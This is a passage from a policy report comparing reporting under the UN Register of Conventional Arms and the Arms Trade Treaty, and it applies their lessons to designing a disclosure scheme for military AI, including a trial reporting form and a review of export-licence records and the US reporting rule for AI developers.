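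The decline in reporting has removed little information about where tanks and aircraft went. It matters more to someone who wants reassurance about a particular country, because that country's entry may now be blank. Holtom and colleagues found that by 2022 participation had dropped sharply in Latin America and the Caribbean, and no African state had reported for several years.

Many of those states were reporting to the ATT, which covers small arms as a full category. Most countries import rifles or pistols in a normal year, while few import warships. Of the 50 states with public ATT reports for 2024, 46 reported imports, and 23 of those reported only small arms and light weapons. Only four of the 50 declared no imports or exports. Far more would have had nothing to report under the Register's seven main categories.

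The 2022 experts tried to make it easier for states to report that they had no transfers. They recommended a working form for the rolling nil return and an informal "group of friends", governments that would encourage others to take part (UNODA 2022). Submissions rose afterwards, but another change that began at about the same time probably mattered more.

### One report for two instruments

The ATT's members agreed in 2021 to add the box that lets a government share its report with the Register. Holtom and colleagues found that 18 states with public ATT reports had ticked the box by mid-October 2022. Eleven of them already appeared in the Register's figures, so the box added only seven in its first year. Its use has since grown, and states have agreed to share 31 of their ATT reports for 2021, 35 for 2022 and 41 for each year from 2023 to 2025. The 41 shared reports for 2025 were 59% of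 the ATT reports received, and the Register had 72 reports in all for that year by late August 2026.

Some of those 41 governments would have reported to the Register anyway. If the share of genuine additions were the same as in 2022, about 16 of the 72 reports would exist only because of the box. The share may be higher now, because a government that relies on the box has no reason to file separately. A government that restricts its ATT report to other members has a reason to leave the box empty, because the Register publishes what it receives.

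Other attempts to make reporting easier have done less. The ATT secretariat offers an online reporting tool, but states used it for only 6 reports covering 2025, down from 13 covering 2018. The 20 members that replied to a secretariat survey about the tool mostly blamed its low use on a lack of awareness or training and a preference for a Word or PDF file that officials can edit offline. The same website has a platform where members can exchange information, but the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting says nobody has ever used it for that purpose.

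The UN's parallel scheme for military spending is another reason not to expect too much from shorter forms. Under UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), governments may choose between a standardised form, a simplified form, a form that asks for a single figure and a nil report. Almost any finance ministry could supply a single figure, yet only 57 states reported their military spending in 2024, down from 63 the year before. The Register received more reports in both years. The box on the ATT form seems to have worked better because officials who have filled in that form don't need to file a second report at all.

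### Weighing the explanations

The 2022 experts gave several reasons for the Register's decline. Many governments have no staff assigned to collect the data, they face a growing number of reporting requests, and the UN office that runs the Register is too small to follow up with those that do not report. Some governments also see little connection between the Register and what worries them most, such as terrorism or organised crime.

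The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) sorts the obstacles to reporting into four types: poor awareness of the duty, lack of capacity, bureaucratic problems, and political or security concerns. It concludes that a shortage of resources underlies many of the others. Its research drew on governments' own accounts of their difficulties, including answers to a questionnaire for states that do not report. This evidence is useful but biased towards capacity problems, because a diplomat can admit to being short of staff more comfortably than to thinking the report pointless.

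Lack of staff could explain why some states have never reported to the ATT. Small arms are harder to report because police forces, customs offices and armies may each hold part of the data. But staffing explains the Register's history less well, since more than 120 governments reported in 2001 and many of them were no richer or better staffed then than they are now. A state with nothing to declare can also report that in a few minutes.

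Another UN scheme suggests that whether states report depends a great deal on the subject. Under the 2001 Programme of Action on illicit small arms, which is not a treaty, states report every two years on what they have done to control these weapons. According to UNODA, 96 countries reported in 2020, 90 in 2022 and 100 in 2024. The Register received at most 71 reports in 2024. Reporting every two years is less work than reporting every year, which explains some of the difference. But some governments that supposedly lack the staff to report to the Register still submitted voluntary reports on small arms, a problem that many of them face at home.

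Duplication is another plausible cause. When the Register began, there were few similar reporting systems. A European state may now report to the Register, the ATT, the OSCE and the EU, and also send the UN its military spending. The take-up of the shared report suggests that officials welcome less duplication. However, duplication can't explain the gaps in ATT reporting, since most governments that never report to the treaty don't report to the Register either.

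Neither instrument penalises a state that fails to report, which probably explains why gaps in ATT reporting last so long. A government can miss ten legally required reports in a row and still attend the next conference as a member. The lack of penalties does not explain why fewer states reported to the Register after 2001, because it dates from the Register's start.

States seem to have stopped reporting to the Register mainly because its seven categories had little relevance to them, while the ATT has trouble getting reports from new members that lack the offices to prepare them. Training and money can help those members, but would do much less for a government that sees no use in reporting.

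### How much of the trade the reports cover

The Register looks far more successful when measured by weapons instead of states. UNODA says it covers around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade. It can do this with reports from only 39% of the UN's members because a few countries export most of the weapons. In SIPRI's data for 2012 to 2021, which Holtom and colleagues use, the five largest exporters account for 75% of the volume and the 20 largest for 98%.

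Nearly all of those exporters report fairly often. All 20 of the largest exporters of 1992 to 2021 had reported to the Register at least once, and half of them had done so for at least 27 of the 30 years. According to UNIDIR, the 20 largest of 2012 to 2021 had all published information on their exports through the Register or the ATT, whereas only a handful of them published any thirty years earlier. Coverage is also better because both the exporter and the importer can report a transfer. When Germany reports a shipment of tanks, the tanks are on record even if the buyer never reports them.

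The 90% estimate is best read as an upper limit on what the public learns. China and Russia tell the Register only the number of items in each category, not the models, and exporters may leave out individual deals. More countries now build foreign designs at home under licence, and governments do not report those weapons as transfers.

The ATT covers a much smaller share of the arms trade, even though its reports are compulsory. *Status of Participation* (Solmirano 2026) compares the treaty's membership with SIPRI's list of the 50 largest exporters in 2021 to 2025. Thirty-three are states parties, with about 43% of world exports. Eleven others, with 48.5%, have signed the treaty but not joined it, and five, with 8.5%, have not signed.

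The United States supplies 42% of the world's arms exports, according to SIPRI figures in the Takshashila Institution's *New Trends in Arms Transfers*. It signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but later announced that it did not intend to join. Israel and Turkey have also signed but not ratified. Russia is the largest exporter that never signed. China, which supplies 5.6%, joined in 2020 and reports every year, but only to other members.

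So the voluntary Register covers about nine-tenths of the trade, while the binding treaty requires reports only from states that account for less than half of it. Large exporters that refuse to join the treaty have still been willing to use the Register. According to the UN transcript of a General Assembly First Committee debate in October 2025, Russia criticised the conduct of some ATT members but described the Register as a key instrument of transparency. It was also sceptical of attempts to widen the Register's scope, so its support may not extend beyond the present list of weapons.

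### What a legal duty adds

As of August 2026, the ATT had received reports from 61% of the states that owed them, while 39% of UN members reported to the Register in 2025. This gap may overstate the effect of legal obligation, because states chose to join the ATT, and a government willing to accept a duty to report is probably more willing to report even without one.

The two instruments also differ in more than their legal force. The ATT covers small arms in full and lets a state keep its report from the public. In the autumn of 2022, Holtom and colleagues counted 64 ATT reports for 2021 and 41 submissions to the Register. Twenty of the ATT reports were restricted, so the public could read only 44, three more than the Register's total. Those 20 states may have reported because of the legal duty or because they could do so confidentially, and we can't tell which from these counts.

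The Programme of Action has no legal force, yet it attracts more reports than the ATT. The evidence is consistent with a treaty duty having a modest effect on reporting. The duty gives officials in willing governments a reason to ask other ministries for data, and it gives other states a reason to ask about a missing report. It has not brought reports from governments that lack interest or staff, and it cannot bind countries that stay outside the treaty.

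Domestic law may matter more. Holtom and colleagues note that many of the largest exporters report because their national laws or regulations require it. A parliament that expects figures every year will notice when they don't arrive, and the office that prepares them can send much the same data abroad with little extra work. For military AI, the closest equivalent is the American list for Congress. The department could start from that list, though it would have to remove some details before sharing it with other countries.

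### Exporters or absentees?

A handful of countries lead in military AI, with the United States and China well ahead of most others. Their disclosures would matter far more than how many states report. If a hundred governments filed nil returns but the United States and China did not report, participation would look high and readers would learn very little.

The leaders have large defence ministries with procurement records and lawyers, so they do not share the problems of Grenada or Guinea, and most of them already report arms exports to somebody. The American record is the most hopeful part of the comparison because it shows that a state can reject a binding duty to disclose and still disclose voluntarily. The United States has stayed out of the ATT, but it is among the large exporters whose regular reports give the Register its coverage.

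Arms exports are unusual among military secrets. The buyer knows what it has received, the exporter has a licence on file, and trade journalists often learn of the deal before either government reports it. Disclosure therefore reveals little that a determined rival could not find out. Software that an army builds itself or licenses at home leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find.

National production is therefore a closer comparison than exports. In 2022, only four states told the Register what they had acquired from their own industries the year before. The UN had asked the same governments, including most of the world's large producers, for these figures and for export figures. Its request for production figures was weaker than its request for export figures, and it had no reference form for them until that year. Even so, most states that routinely report their exports have chosen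 not to report what they acquire from their own industries.

Countries further behind in military AI may be easier to bring in than the Register's history suggests. Many will buy drones with some autonomous functions or license general-purpose models, much as nearly every country buys small arms, so they would have something to report. They might also want to know what their neighbours have. A register of military AI could therefore avoid the Register's collapse in nil returns, but these countries' reports would add little about the most capable systems.

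It would also be hard to tell how much such a register had missed. SIPRI keeps its own count of arms transfers from open sources, so researchers can estimate what share of the trade governments report. No comparable count exists for military AI, so people could mistake a low level of disclosure for full disclosure.

On present evidence, the states leading in military AI would behave more like arms producers guarding information about their own arsenals than like exporters reporting a sale. The American, Russian and Israeli votes against resolution 80/58 also suggest this.

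## Deciding what has to be reported

The Register counts objects. An official checks each weapon's type and, for most types, whether a measurement such as weight, calibre or range meets a threshold. Each weapon that qualifies adds one to the total, so a tank counts the same whether its gunsight is thirty years old or the latest model.

The measurements stand in for military power, since a bigger gun usually fires a heavier shell and a heavier vehicle usually carries thicker armour. Officials can read them off a manufacturer's data sheet, and officials in different countries will normally get the same answer. A few definitions also refer to equipment. For example, a ship below the weight limit still counts as a warship if it can launch missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres.

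Readers learn little from a count that doesn't name the type of weapon. Russia reported that it had delivered 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type, according to Holtom and colleagues, while Belarus specified that the four it sent to Serbia were MiG-29 fighters. *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman) describes a British report for the same year that included a replica of a 1940s German Tiger tank, exported to a museum. The replica evidently met the physical criteria for reporting, though it poses no military threat. The same report gave no detailed description of more than 600 exported missiles.

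### How a category changes

Changes to the Register start with the government experts who review it about every three years. The 2022 group had members from 20 states, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These groups work by consensus, so any member can block a change. Their recommendations go to the General Assembly for approval.

The groups have found it easiest to change numerical thresholds. They lowered the threshold for artillery from 100 to 75 millimetres in 2003 and the one for warships to 500 tonnes in 2006. Adding new kinds of weapon has taken much longer. Wezeman and Wezeman judge the groups "generally unsuccessful" in developing the Register since 2003.

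American forces first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. When negotiators copied the Register's headings into the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its fourth category was still called "combat aircraft". The 2016 group added fixed-wing armed drones to that category. The 2022 group agreed to add armed drones with rotors to the category for attack helicopters, according to the United Nations record of a First Committee meeting that October. Some governments may have reported armed drones under the old headings, but for fifteen years or more each government had to decide for itself whether they belonged there.

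The two resulting descriptions do not match. According to UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems*, a drone with rotors must have "an integrated fire control and aiming system" to count, while a fixed-wing drone needs no such equipment. A shop-bought quadcopter that soldiers have rigged to drop grenades would therefore probably fall outside the Register, while a small fixed-wing drone carrying the same grenades would fall inside it. The fire-control clause is also about as close as the Register comes to describing what a weapon's electronics do. It requires an aiming system but does not distinguish between a person choosing the target and software choosing it.

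Neither change binds the members of the ATT. Article 5(3) requires national definitions to cover at least what the Register's descriptions covered when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. UNODA notes that some members report armed drones anyway. *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026), by Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, calls for "concrete mechanisms" to close gaps in the list of weapons and warns that the members' working group on implementation could otherwise lose direction. The treaty's legally binding list has thus been harder to update than the Register's voluntary one.

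Small arms have moved even more slowly. Every expert group has discussed making them a full eighth category, according to Holtom and colleagues, but none has gone further than the "seven-plus-one" formula of 2016. The 2022 group wrote a description of small arms and recommended placing it just below the seven categories, where officials would be more likely to see it. *FC 2022 Update 3* (2022), a bulletin from IANSA, a network of campaigners against gun violence, reports that several governments, including India, Turkey and the United Kingdom, were still asking for a separate category that autumn, just after the group had finished its work, and that Senegal said the Register should "imperatively" include small arms. India, Senegal and the United Kingdom had all had experts in the group.

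Adding a category can change what a register is for. Wezeman and Wezeman point out that small arms were added mainly to help fight illicit trade, which has little to do with reassuring neighbouring armies. Russia has doubts about a wider Register for a different reason. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025), it objects that others have used the Register for purposes outside its scope, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes. The objection has some basis, since the Security Council used the Register's categories to define what states could not sell to North Korea in 2006 and to Iran in 2010. A government asked to accept a reporting category for targeting software might reasonably wonder whether the same words would later appear in a ban.

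The most recent group met from December 2024 to May 2025 under the Argentine diplomat María Jimena Schiaffino. In her opening remarks, recorded in *Group of Governmental Experts on the continuing operation and relevance* (Ebo 2024), she named military AI among the challenges facing the Register. The first week's programme had outside speakers on uncrewed vessels and ammunition, but none on AI.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly decided to adapt the Register's scope as the group had recommended in its report, A/80/121. The changes did not add a main category. UNODA's February 2026 request to governments for reports still refers to seven main categories, with small arms as the "plus one", and does not mention software or AI.

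Even a change that everyone accepts takes years to appear in the data. The Assembly called for this group in late 2022, the experts first met two years later, and the first reports after the Assembly's decision were due on 31 May 2026. A new kind of weapon that appeared in early 2023 would first have been reported more than three years later.

### What an army builds for itself

These revisions were mostly about weapons that cross borders. For weapons from national production, the Register has hardly moved since 1991.

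By the end of 2022, governments had submitted 56 reports on transfers in 2021. Wezeman and Wezeman found that 18 of them also gave military holdings, meaning the weapons a state's forces already have, and four gave national production. Some of the 52 states that left out production have no arms industry and so had nothing to report. China, India and Russia have arms industries but reported neither holdings nor production. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom provided data of this kind, though in very uneven detail.

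According to UNIDIR, every expert group since 1994 has considered giving production the same status as imports. The only result has been the optional form of 2022. The Assembly's language has become a little firmer. It used "invites" in 1991 to ask states to report production and "calls upon" in December 2025, though the 2025 text asks them to do so only "voluntarily" and if they are "in a position to do so".

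Stronger commitments elsewhere have not produced much either. The inter-American convention requires reports on national production, but Wezeman and Wezeman found only one public record of a report under it since 2015, from Chile in 2021. The OSCE's Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures from 2011, requires a yearly exchange of data on holdings and procurement of major arms. Wezeman and Wezeman report that only five OSCE states gave figures for holdings and none for national production.

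Holtom and colleagues call the Register's lighter treatment of producers discriminatory and favour changing it, though they do not expect many more states to report as a result.

A register of transfers would leave out most military AI. The American and Chinese armed forces get most of theirs from their own laboratories and domestic companies. An army can also gain a new capability without buying anything, by retraining a model it already has. The register would mainly show what smaller countries import from the few exporters, and would omit most of what the exporters keep for themselves.

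A disclosure duty for military AI would therefore have to start from what armed forces use, wherever it came from. Governments have resisted that kind of disclosure for more than thirty years. The only mildly encouraging figure is that more states reported their holdings than reported their production. A list of what is in service may be easier to obtain than a list of what was acquired last year, perhaps because a list of what is in service reveals less about how fast a state is rearming.

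### Three AI systems on today's form

Suppose an army acquires three AI systems in 2025: a batch of 200 loitering munitions, a decision-support system for targeting, and a licence to use a general-purpose model. All three come from foreign companies, the case in which the Register is most likely to record them.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target, then flies into it and explodes. The exported munitions have a range of 40 kilometres and software that lets them pick out and attack vehicles without an operator's approval. UNODA describes loitering munitions as systems that are themselves the weapon, but does not assign them to a category. The exporter could report them as combat aircraft, although that description better fits an aircraft that fires or drops its weapons. The missile category looks like a closer match, since it starts at a range of 25 kilometres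 and the 1991 text extends it to remotely piloted vehicles with the characteristics of a missile. The drafters of that text did not have to decide whether a munition that finds its own targets is "remotely piloted".

If the exporter reports the munitions as missiles, the entry gives the category, the buyer's name and the number 200. If the remarks column is empty, a reader cannot tell them from 200 ordinary rockets. A model name would let the reader look up the manufacturer's brochure, but the reader still would not know which targets this buyer's version attacks or whether an operator has to approve each one. A version with a range of 15 kilometres might not appear at all, even if it ran the same software.

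In March 2026 the manufacturer sends an update that lets the munitions attack people as well as vehicles. This is probably the most important change of the year for anyone living near the border. But the army still has 200 munitions, so neither government has anything new to report.

The decision-support system runs on the army's own servers and ranks possible targets for officers in twelve headquarters. It fits none of the seven categories. The optional forms for holdings and production cover the same major weapons, so a government that wanted to declare the system would have no row for it. UNODA says states may also share national policies, legislation and doctrine through the Register, and a government could describe the software there. But readers could not add up such descriptions or compare them across countries.

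It is also unclear what number the government would enter, since it has signed one contract, installed the software in twelve places and given accounts to several hundred officers. Next year it could install the software in another fifty headquarters at almost no cost and without a delivery.

The general-purpose model stays in the company's data centre, and staff reach it over a secure connection. They might run thousands of sessions at once during a crisis and very few in a quiet week. The company replaces the model several times a year, so the version in use in December may do things that the version licensed in January could not. One licence also covers very different work, so an officer can use the model both to tidy up a memo and to compare plans for an attack.

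Counting tanks is useful because they are expensive, change slowly and can be in only one place at a time, so the number an owner has limits what it can do with them next year. Counting copies of software doesn't establish a similar limit, because the owner can make more copies, the supplier can change the software overnight, and the amount in use through cloud access varies by the hour.

The number of physical weapons that carry AI is still worth reporting, because 200 loitering munitions can hit at most 200 targets, however good their software is. But the number doesn't measure what makes these weapons different from older ones.

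### Other units of account

Governments could base reporting on any of several units other than the single weapon. Each would leave different things unreported and reveal different information to a rival.

| Unit | What it captures | How a state could game it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A named product in development or use | Put many tools under one name | Which products exist, and roughly how many |
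| Function | What the software does, such as selecting targets | Describe selection as recommendation | How far automation has gone, though not how well it works |
| Programme | Money and purpose, often years before use | Fold the AI into a larger budget line, such as an aircraft upgrade | Priorities and future plans |
| Contract | Supplier, value and date | Develop in-house or buy through a subcontractor | Who supplies the armed forces, and at what price |
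| Incident | Harm or malfunction in actual use | Blame the operator, or do not investigate | Weaknesses that an enemy could exploit |
| Computing power | The scale of training or running large models | Buy a trained model, or use a civilian data centre | The size of the effort, but little about its purpose |

The named system is the easiest unit to list, and the American report to Congress on autonomous weapons already uses something like it. But a list of names doesn't show how widely a system is used or when it gains new functions. The Maven Smart System would be one entry whether a hundred officers used it or twenty thousand, and it would still be one entry after its supplier added a tool that did something quite new.

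Reporting by function deals with that problem. If states must report any software that selects targets, the duty applies whatever the product is called and whoever made it, and the update that added people to the munitions' targets would require a new entry. The weak point is the line between selecting a target and recommending one. If the software shows an officer a single target and strikes unless the officer objects within twenty seconds, a government could call this a recommendation because the officer can refuse it.

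A better question is what happens if the operator does nothing. If the weapon still fires, the software has selected the target. Two officials should usually agree on the answer, as they would on the calibre of a gun. The answer would not show whether an officer approves every suggestion without reading it. Detecting that would require figures on how often officers reject the software's suggestions, and few armed forces would hand those over.

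Spending is easier to trace than software. A programme may appear in a budget years before soldiers receive anything, so reporting by programme suits a scheme meant to give early warning. Reporting by contract has the advantage that both parties keep records. Readers would learn little about use from either. The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 with four AI companies, for example, gave only a ceiling on spending, which doesn't show how much the military used the models. Reporting by contract would also leave out any software an army writes for itself.

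Incidents are the only unit on the list that concerns what a system has done. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The Register would not have helped anyone foresee this, because its missile category excludes large surface-to-air missiles like the Patriot's. An incident report could have warned every other army that owned the same batteries.

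However, incident reporting makes an army that investigates its mistakes look worse than one that doesn't, because it will have more incidents to report. An enemy could also use a detailed report to learn how to fool the system. And incidents don't belong on a yearly form, because other users should hear about them within weeks.

Computing power misses too much to be a good measure of military AI, though it is easy to express as a number and outsiders might find large data centres easier to check than lines of code. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Software that recognises a truck from a drone can run on a small chip and takes a tiny fraction of that computing power to train. An army that licenses a large model does none of the training itself. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives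 it some of the same abilities at far lower cost.

A system's function seems the best test of whether a state must report it. Reports can conveniently list each system by name, with a count of any physical weapons. Contracts and computing power are more useful as supporting evidence.

### Capability thresholds and a three-year cycle

Governments could instead copy the Register's method more directly by setting a numerical threshold, as they did with calibre. States would then report any model that scored above it on an agreed test. This would be difficult because the scores rise so fast.

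METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, it would double ten times in three years, increasing about a thousandfold.

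The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If experts set the threshold at 27 hours today, it would cover only the leading models. If the trend held until the next review, the leading models would manage tasks of around 27,000 hours, or almost fourteen years of full-time work, and much weaker models would have passed the threshold long before. States would then have to report almost every model they used. A threshold set high enough to avoid this would cover no models at first and might then cover a great many within a few months.

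A fixed threshold for computing power would fail differently. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, models the experts meant to include would fall below the threshold.

METR's figures are a limited guide to military AI. A model that can finish a week of programming is not necessarily any better at recognising a tank under a camouflage net, and armed forces often take years to adopt what companies already sell. Nobody knows whether the trend will last three more years. Most importantly, rapid progress does not make a functional definition out of date. "Attacks a target without a person's approval" will mean the same in 2029 as it does now. The Register, by contrast, fell behind on armed drones because its categories named types of aircraft.

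Where a scheme needs numerical thresholds, it also needs a quicker way to change them. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models and lets the European Commission amend that figure without a new law. A treaty could describe reportable systems by function in its main text and put any thresholds in an annex that a technical committee revises every year by majority vote. States that worry about reporting categories turning into embargo lists would be reluctant to give up their veto, but they might accept majority voting on the numbers alone.

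### A trial form

The form below shows how the three systems from the earlier example might appear in a report on 2026, with invented details. A government would fill in a column for each system that selects or attacks targets, recommends targets to a person, or helps plan operations that involve force. It would leave out systems that only do payroll or order spare parts.

| Field | Loitering munition | Decision-support system | General-purpose model |
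|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Selects and attacks vehicles and people | Ranks targets for approval | Compares plans for operations |
| If the operator does nothing | It attacks | No attack follows | No attack follows |
| Origin | Imported | Imported, runs on army servers | Foreign licence, runs on the supplier's servers |
| Scale | 200 munitions | 12 headquarters | 1 command |
| Status | In service since June 2025 | In service since September 2025 | On trial since February 2026 |
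| Functions added this year | Attacks on people, from March | None | Operational planning, from February |

A neighbouring government would learn from this that the army has weapons that attack people without an operator's approval and that it had none a year earlier, but not how accurate they are, where they are based or how to jam them. With the "origin" row, governments would report domestically made weapons in the same way as imports, which they have never managed to do in the Register. They could add a line on whether lawyers had reviewed the system.

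The form is weakest on general-purpose models. Officers may start using a licensed model for planning months before anyone in the ministry finds out, so even an honest official would leave it off. Asking commands once a year what they use such models for would help, though it would take some staff time. A defence ministry that tried to list every use might end up with an inventory as long as those of the American civilian agencies. If the form gave each system one column and covered only work connected with force, it would be short for most countries.

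"Helps plan operations" is also so vague that a government could include almost anything or almost nothing. Before adopting such a form, governments could ask officials from several countries to fill it in separately for the same invented systems and compare the results. The officials would agree within minutes on whether to report a tank if they had its data sheet, but if half of them left the licensed model off the form, the definition would not be ready.

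## From company records to national reports

Officials can fill in a form like this only if someone tells them what the armed forces are using. In the arms trade, most of the information comes from companies, which give it to their own government to get and keep export licences. The government then passes a small part of it on to other states.

### What an exporter tells its government

The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the British procedure. A company that wants to sell night-vision sights abroad, for example, applies online and says who will use them and for what purpose. It attaches technical specifications so that officials can check whether the sights are on a control list. The foreign and defence ministries then advise on the risks, such as internal repression or diversion to another user. In 2025 officials issued 10,414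 standard licences, refused 501 applications and found in another 2,865 cases that the goods needed no licence.

The buyer often has to sign an end-user certificate, which states who will hold the goods and may forbid passing them on without permission. When the goods leave, the exporter makes a customs declaration that cites the licence. Some companies hold an "open" licence, which covers repeated shipments of specified goods to approved destinations. They don't have to state quantities or values in advance, but many must send the government a yearly return on how they used the licence. Officials compile the national report from licences, customs declarations, company returns or a mix of these.

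An exporter's government usually knows the weapon model, the end user and which sales it has refused. Most of this information never reaches the other members of the Arms Trade Treaty. In *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, Costa and Holtom (2026) count 34 members that have included information on end use or end users in their annual reports. The Netherlands publishes its refusals with the intended recipient and the reason, and Romania publishes details of arms in transit through its territory. The treaty does not require annual reports to cover refusals or transit, and governments that already prepare such data for their parliaments leave them out.

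### Licences and deliveries

Article 12 of the treaty obliges an exporting state to keep records of either the exports it authorises or the exports that actually take place. A government can therefore comply by keeping records of the licences it issues, without finding out what its companies shipped. The treaty encourages, but does not require, states to record quantities, models and end users.

The two kinds of record can differ greatly. The table shows some national totals for 2024 from the Council of the European Union's *Twenty-Seventh Annual Report* (2026) on arms exports.

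| Country | Licences issued (€ billion) | Actual exports (€ billion) | Exports as a share of licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 17.0 | 1.1 | 6% |
| Spain | 16.8 | 2.8 | 17% |
| Poland | 12.9 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Netherlands | 1.9 | 2.0 | 106% |
| Czechia | 1.5 | 3.7 | 242% |
| Germany | 12.8 | No figure | – |
| France | 225.6 | No figure | – |

Most of Slovakia's gap comes from ammunition, for which it issued licences worth €12.0 billion and recorded exports of €0.8 billion. Companies may deliver over several years, and some licensed sales never happen. Czechia's recorded exports exceeded its reported licences, partly because its companies were shipping under licences from earlier years. Its licence figure also omits the general and global licences that cover transfers to several EU countries at once.

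French companies need a licence before they begin negotiating an arms sale, so France licenses bids that may fail. French arms orders came to €21.6 billion in 2024, according to Großwald's *France's 2025 Arms Exports Hold at EUR 21.2 Billion*, which summarises the defence ministry's report to parliament. That is less than a tenth of the value of the licences France issued that year. Those licences made up 71% of the €316.6 billion that EU members issued in total, so anyone who used the EU total to measure arms exports would mostly be counting French bids.

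The Council of the European Union warns that each government compiles its statistics differently and that "no uniform standard is used". It names six members that give no value for actual exports, including Belgium, Germany and Greece. The export figures for Estonia and France are also blank. Latvia says in a note that it does not provide export data, but the table contains Latvian export figures. In every category except small arms, these match its licence values to the euro, so somebody seems to have copied the licence figures.

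Reports under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) are getting a little clearer about the difference between authorised and actual transfers. The ATT Monitor, a civil society project that assesses the reports, told the treaty's 2026 conference that more states were making this distinction than a year earlier.

### Where the records run out

Germany can't rely on its customs records because customs codes don't match the military list that licensing officials use. A code may not show whether a part is for a tank or a tractor. Companies also make no customs declaration when they send goods to another EU country. Britain has data on how companies use their licences, but not in a form it can add up and publish. Publishing the data is a "long-held ambition" of the British licensing unit, which is still working with the tax authority on a system to do so. A new computer system also left gaps in Britain's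 published licensing statistics for more than two years.

Components are harder to follow than finished weapons. According to Control Arms, only 53 ATT members control exports of parts, though the treaty obliges all of them to. Governments that build a weapon together may also deliberately reduce the paperwork to save time. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Arms export controls, European cooperative programmes and Strategic autonomy* describes an arrangement in which components need no export licences and only the country that exports the finished product issues one. The country that made a missile's guidance system may then have no licence on file for the missile's final buyer. The European Commission wants more joint production and simpler transfers inside the EU, as FEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, explains, so such gaps will probably grow.

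Software and technical data are the hardest exports to report, because a company can send them without a customs declaration. In 2024, EU governments issued 932 licences for military software, worth €4.3 billion, and 3,172 for military technology, worth €14.4 billion. But the figures for actual exports are hard to reconcile with the licences. Spain licensed €1.8 billion of technology and recorded exports of €7 million, while Sweden licensed €20 million and recorded €489 million. Differences in method probably explain much of this, but a reader can't tell from these numbers how much military technology either country exported.

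Technical assistance can leave still less of a record. American rules require approval before a company trains a foreign army to use or maintain listed weapons. Britain issued only four technical assistance licences in 2025, all under its sanctions on Russia, though British companies surely gave foreign forces more help than that. The same gap would matter for AI, because a company's engineers may spend months adapting a general-purpose model to a ministry's data, and their work could add more to the army's capabilities than the original licence did.

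### Why companies answer

Exporters accept the paperwork because they need the licences. British inspectors visit companies and compare their records with the terms of their licences. They also inspect companies that hold standard licences and send software or data electronically. These transfers may involve no physical goods for customs officers to check.

Officials carried out 383 checks in 2025, sent 66 warning letters and suspended the licences of two exporters for repeated breaches. The tax authority agreed four settlements, worth £4.3 million in total, with companies that had exported without a licence. It also received 267 voluntary disclosures, in which exporters reported their own possible breaches. Companies also ask the government about possible customers before they have a sale to license. The government answered 9,827 of these enquiries and replied with a warning in 1,085 cases.

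These duties don't produce perfect records. Of the companies that had a routine inspection in 2025, only 37% were fully compliant, and 18% received the worst grade, for errors such as shipping goods that their licence did not cover. But when inspectors revisited 60 companies that had failed an earlier check, only 5 were still in the worst grade. Some may have improved by giving up licences they were misusing, but that also ends the misuse.

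A government that sends an inaccurate report to other governments doesn't face the inspections or penalties that a company does. Nobody from the ATT secretariat visits its licensing office, and it exports without a permit that other states could suspend. It can go on exporting even if it sends no report, whereas a British company that failed to send in its open licence returns could lose the licence.

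This difference in stakes is probably the most useful lesson from the arms trade for disclosing military AI. Companies will report to a government that controls something they want, but they only have to report what that government decides to ask for. ATT members have recently debated whether arms companies should assess the human rights risks of a sale themselves, even after a government has approved it. Under UN guidance, they should, but Control Arms reports that the treaty's working group recommended only further consultations on voluntary guidance.

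### The American reporting duty for AI developers

The United States briefly made AI developers report to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are very large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry to judge whether that industry can support national defence. The reporting duty therefore had a military legal basis, although most of the models were commercial products.

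The department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have required companies to notify the department each quarter if they had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model or planned to do so within six months. Owners of computing clusters would also have had to report if a cluster could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and its machines were joined by fast enough networks. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

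After a notification, officials would have sent the company questions on:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

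The company would have had 30 days to answer, and 14 days to resubmit an incomplete answer. If it had nothing further to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

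In some ways this was a better design than the ATT's. Officials would have learned of large training runs in advance and could have insisted on a complete answer. They would also have known whether a company had nothing to report or had failed to reply, at least until its seven quarters were up. But the answers were to remain confidential, so the public and other governments would have learned nothing from them directly.

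But the department did not list customers among its subjects. A developer could have answered every question about training, weights and testing without naming any army that used its model. Officials could perhaps have asked about customers under the last heading, which was very broad. The rule was meant to show what American industry could offer the Pentagon and how dangerous the models might be, so identifying other buyers was a secondary concern.

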